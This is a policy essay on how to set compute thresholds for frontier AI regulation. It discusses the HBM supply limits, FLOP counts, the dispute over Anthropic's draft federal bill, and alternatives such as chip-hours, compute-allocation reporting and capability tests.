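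Some companies can't get HBM just by offering more money. Large buyers have reserved supply years ahead, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. A start-up that wants to build its own AI chip has little chance of competing with them. A small AI developer can rent finished chips instead of buying HBM, but in a shortage cloud companies may save their capacity for larger clients. Chinese developers face a legal barrier in addition to the cost.

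Once a model becomes popular, running it takes much more memory than training it. Suppose ten million people each give an agent one task a day, and each task takes ten million tokens. At the 2,800 tokens per second per H100 that LMSYS reported for DeepSeek's model, serving them would take about 410,000 H100s, nearly 14 times as many as the training run. Again at $25 per gigabyte, their memory would cost about $800 million, or 2.4% of the 2025 market. Agents' conversations tend to be longer than those in the LMSYS test, so the real number would be higher. This demand lasts as long as people use the model, and it adds to everyone else's. The shortage therefore limits how many people can use advanced models, and how much, well before it limits whether anyone can train one.

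A single training run could become large enough to strain the world's supply of HBM. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster has 3.7 million chips. If each had 288 gigabytes of HBM, like the B300, the cluster would contain about a billion gigabytes. At $25 per gigabyte, the memory would cost about $27 billion, or three-quarters of the 2025 HBM market. At half that price, it would still be more than a third. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the American threshold, at which a developer would hardly notice the shortage.

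At today's thresholds, HBM supply limits an industry or a country, while the legal operation count applies to one model. A regulator who knew exactly how much HBM China had could estimate how many chips its companies could build and roughly how many people they could serve, but not whether a particular Chinese model had passed 10^26 FLOP, since a small part of the stock is enough for that. The operation count doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve. Two developers can report the same total when one has enough memory to serve a hundred million users and the other has barely enough to serve its own staff.

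## Would another measure follow the real limits better?

Regulators could replace the operation count or use another measure alongside it. A new measure should rank models by capability and follow the hardware that is actually scarce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, adds that developers should learn early whether a law covers them, and that someone other than the developer should be able to verify the figure. To learn this early enough, developers would need to know the figure before training ends.

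| Measure | Follows capability? | Follows scarce hardware? | Known before training ends? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | Among models of similar age | Well in pretraining, badly when a model generates text | Yes | Partly, through cloud records |
| Cluster size | Weakly | Arithmetic and links, but not memory | Yes, before training starts | Yes, for large sites |
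| Chip-hours | Less well than operations | Better than operations | Roughly | Yes, where the developer rents its chips |
| Division of a company's computing | Not for a single model | Fairly well | Yes, as a running report | Only with an auditor inside |
| Revenue or research spending | Weakly | Loosely | Yes | Yes, where the company publishes audited accounts |
| Capability tests | Yes | No | Only for unfinished versions | Yes, with access to the model |

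### A different line in the same unit

The smallest change is to keep counting operations but set a different threshold. A new threshold would affect how many models the law covers, but it would still not account for the hardware limits on memory and text generation.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that total computing for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 30–40% of it to train models they release. Based on earlier years, they also assumed that about 90% of that share goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They then drew models at random until the computing ran out. The table gives their median forecast of the cumulative number of models released above each threshold, with the 90% range in brackets.

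| Line | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Raising the threshold tenfold delays the growth in the number of models above it by about two years, since the median forecast for 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is close to the median for 10^25 at the end of 2026. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the forecast range. This is a weak check because they had fitted the method partly to those same years.

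They also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing. But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies seldom publish. And a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once a rival trained a model with more than ten times as much compute.

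### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The choice of threshold became a political fight in the United States in October 2026. In June, Anthropic had published a policy framework that called for governments to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that was based on the framework and that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is the same as the European one and a tenth of the one in the state laws.

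*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would also have independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, check models and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

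*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino wrote that lawmakers had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that common federal standards make sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. He argued that a court should have to approve any block because officials could abuse the power. He also said the figures for deaths and damage came from California law.

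None of these reasons explains the choice of 10^25. One possible reason is that, by Sam McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. So the states' threshold doesn't cover them, and a lower one would probably cover many.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected the day after the leak. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected again on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

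Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic already has to comply with the state laws, so a single federal standard would simplify its work, and new fixed costs would burden its smaller rivals more than Anthropic. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups.

The forecast supports part of his objection. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, or a little under three models each. At that ratio, 165 to 306 models at the end of 2028 would come from about 60 to 110 developers. That is five to nine times as many developers as in 2025, but still a small fraction of the companies in Silicon Valley. Some would be Chinese companies that may never release their models in the United States. The true number could be higher, because Kumar and Manning's database misses many models well below the frontier.

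Sacks did say "eventually", which is reasonable given the cost of training. At the price Tencent is reportedly paying for chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Harned cites an older estimate of $7–10 million by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

His comparison with 10^27 is weaker. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models will exceed that figure by the end of 2026, and McCandlish's models at or below 10^26 included some that had pushed the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, Anthropic's line would be about three times higher in effective compute than President Biden's was when he set it in October 2023. Someone who worries about fixed abilities, such as help with a biological weapon, should find 10^25 fairly lenient, but it is too low for someone who wants to regulate only the leaders.

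Congress could address much of Sacks's concern without changing the threshold by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, as the states do.

Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. They objected more to how little it would let the government do about the models it covered than to which models those were. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Anthropic's draft would set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode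 points out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving it in use. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. Both he and Hashim suspect that Anthropic put its business interests first.

These complaints also matter for the threshold, because the operation count is only a first filter. If the review that follows is a cheap audit and a slow court case, lowering the threshold to cover more models achieves little.

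Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive went further and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

### Clusters

President Biden's revoked order also set a hardware threshold for reporting, which covered single data centres with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) and links above 100 gigabits per second. No other cluster rule that has taken effect has set a minimum network speed.

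A cluster rule gives the earliest warning. A site with 100,000 chips takes many months to build and needs a large supply of electricity, so a government can learn about it long before anyone trains a model there. Outsiders can also check on the site using chip sales, power contracts and satellite pictures.

Cluster capacity is a poor guide to capability, because the same site might train one huge model, train twenty small ones or serve customers all day. The order's cluster threshold was also high compared with its threshold for models. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A developer willing to wait 96 days could do the same with 30,000 H100s and stay well below the cluster threshold.

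Including networking brought the rule closer to the real limits, but the threshold of 100 gigabits per second was too low to do much. A chip in a modern AI cluster commonly has a link of 400 gigabits per second to other servers, so almost any cluster built for training passes. The condition could separate AI clusters from ordinary data centres, but not good AI clusters from poor ones. Harned notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, kept both figures but dropped the requirement of a single data centre. That would have closed the loophole for developers who split a cluster among several sites.

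Neither version mentioned memory. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips also omits it, although BIS's rules for chip sales to China now limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP. A cluster rule could add the site's total memory bandwidth, or the HBM in each scale-up domain, which limits how large a model a company can serve cheaply. Chip makers publish these specifications, so the extra reporting would take little work.

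### Chip-hours, memory and money

A regulator could instead count chip-hours, which include the time a chip spends waiting for memory that a count of operations leaves out. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. In the earlier example, a developer with 100,000 H100s spends 50 days on pretraining and then 50 days on reinforcement learning, so each stage takes 120 million H100-hours. Pretraining uses 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning uses 6 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning alone would therefore exceed a threshold of 70 million H100-hours but not one of 10^26 FLOP.

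Records of chips and time already exist. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and tracking chips and time is one of the two methods the European Commission accepts for estimating operations.

The drawback of chip-hours is that a poorly engineered run uses more of them for the same computation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes twice as many chip-hours at 20% utilisation as at 40%, but the finished model is no better. For pretraining, chip-hours therefore follow capability less well than operations do.

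Chips also differ, so the law would need a way to convert between them. An H20 has 0.15 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Ten thousand H20s running for 100 days would therefore count as 3.6 million H100-hours by speed or 29 million by bandwidth, and the right figure depends on whether they were pretraining a model or generating text.

The roofline model suggests a way around this. A regulator could pick a reference chip and charge every task the time that chip would need:

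time = the greater of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

With an H100 as the reference, generating one token for one user with a 70-gigabyte model takes 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic and 21 milliseconds of reading from memory, so the measure counts 21 milliseconds. Compared with counting operations, this would give about the same total for pretraining and a much higher one for decoding.

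This measure would follow the hardware better than anything in current law, but it would be hard to apply in practice. The bytes read per token depend on how many requests the operator groups together. With seven users on the chip, each holding a conversation of 4,000 tokens, the time counted per token falls from 21 milliseconds to about 3.4. A developer cannot calculate this figure in advance from the size of the model and the amount of text, and an outsider would need detailed logs to check it.

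Training cost is a cruder measure, but it reflects all of the hardware, because a chip's price rises when any of its components, including HBM, runs short. SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. New York's first version of the RAISE Act included a similar figure for spending on compute, which legislators later removed. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that costs are comparable between developers, since one company may rent its chips at the market price while another owns them or has built them itself.

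### How companies divide their computing

All of these measures apply to a training run or a site, and no threshold covers the computing a developer uses to run its models in-house, which can be enormous. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have companies publish how they divide all the computing they use.

Each company would log every job's chip-hours, user, chip type, model and data, and whether its output goes into training. It would convert the total into H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. In one invented example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the computing, serving customers takes 21%, safety filters take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify each report, and the company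 would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it says does not advance capabilities.

The proposal counts the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning, the synthetic data it writes and the agents that work for the company's own researchers. Because the unit is time on a chip, slow decode counts in full. However, converting that time to H100-equivalents brings back the exchange-rate problem, and the report does not rank individual models.

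Checking is the hard part. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, because a company could use someone else's computers or label capability research as safety work. They estimate that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive them, but nobody has tested that figure on a real company.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such reports into limits. The government might require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research with published code and results. A company with 100,000 H100s would then have 5,000 left for everything else, and at 40% utilisation these would take 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A company with a million H100s would take 58 days, so a fixed share restrains the largest companies least. Lifland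 and colleagues would adjust the shares as measured capabilities change.

Anthropic has voluntarily moved some way towards this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published a snapshot of how it allocates compute and said it would let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Because Anthropic chose the categories itself, the evaluators' access will matter more than the first figures.

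A law could also require reports on inference alone. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that fifteen use technology that large providers already run. They work when the company cooperates and users have modest skill, but none is adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting training operations does not.

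### Revenue and research spending

The state laws already use a revenue line of $500 million, beside the operation count, to decide which developers carry the heavier duties.

Revenue is easy to know before training and easy to check in audited accounts, but it tracks capability poorly. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company measures such as headcount, because small firms like DeepSeek can build influential models. Such measures may also cover big companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Revenue can likewise miss developers of capable models. Under SB 53, a start-up with several billion dollars from investors but no revenue yet could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

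A threshold based on spending on AI research and computing would cover that start-up. At $1.60 per chip-hour, $500 million rents about 36,000 H100s for a year, enough for 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It would also cover a company that trains several strong models just below 10^26 FLOP, and the experiments used to find better algorithms. Spending would be harder to check than revenue, because a diversified company's accounts do not usually separate AI from its other research.

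### Capability tests

Testing the finished model is the most direct approach. If legislators worry about cyberattacks, they can have models tested on how well they find weaknesses in software. Bommasani and colleagues compare such testing with the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by measuring the lead.

Capability tests don't measure hardware, which may be an advantage, because they detect a dangerous model whether its developer used pretraining, distillation or longer reasoning. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests.

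But a test's result depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games, depending on the reasoning effort and the software around the model. A legal threshold in the middle of that range would be of little use unless the law also fixed the test conditions, and developers could then tune their models to those conditions. Bommasani and colleagues think tests are promising for safety policy, but that regulators and companies have yet to agree on which ones to trust.

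Tests also come late. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, but it cannot know the final result. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights against theft, make sense only if they start before the final model can be tested.

The EU combines the two approaches. When the Commission designates a model that the operation count misses, it can consider the evidence in Annex XIII of the AI Act, including benchmark results, energy use, data set size and the number of parameters. The parameter count is the closest any of these laws comes to measuring memory, since it shows how much HBM a model fills, including the experts not used for a given token. The annex also counts users, and having at least 10,000 registered business customers in the EU weighs in favour of designation. The number of users tracks the memory needed for serving much more closely than training compute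 does, but nobody knows it until after release.

### Changing a line once it is law

Every measure on the list will need revision, and the laws differ in who can revise it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technological changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make it necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It may also add benchmarks and indicators, but the article does not clearly let it replace operations with a different unit.

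In California, a change that the Department of Technology recommends takes effect only if the Legislature passes it. That is slower, but lawmakers can choose any measure.

The California Report, published in June 2025 before SB 53 passed, recommended using training compute only as an easy-to-apply first filter and never alone. It also called for a way to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold. SB 53 follows the first recommendation only in part, because its frontier rules exclude any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its capabilities.

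*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California handles risk for years. Some of its contributors have since joined companies that such laws regulate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI.

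*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, makes the most definite proposal. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly, in consultation with industry. The think tank cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 and argues that legislators meant to cover only a handful. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help to fund.

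A growing number of covered models does not by itself prove that the threshold is wrong, because if 200 models can do serious harm, the law should cover all 200. The stronger argument for the proposal is that it deals with distilled models and long reasoning, which no operation count will. However, a developer would not know for certain that the definition covered a model until after training it. Using the operation count as an early warning and basing the final decision on tests would avoid this problem, and would be close to what the EU already does.

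California's first annual recommendation is due in 2027. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft with its original wording on state law, most of the rules that depend on California's definition would be void, and the federal threshold would replace that definition.
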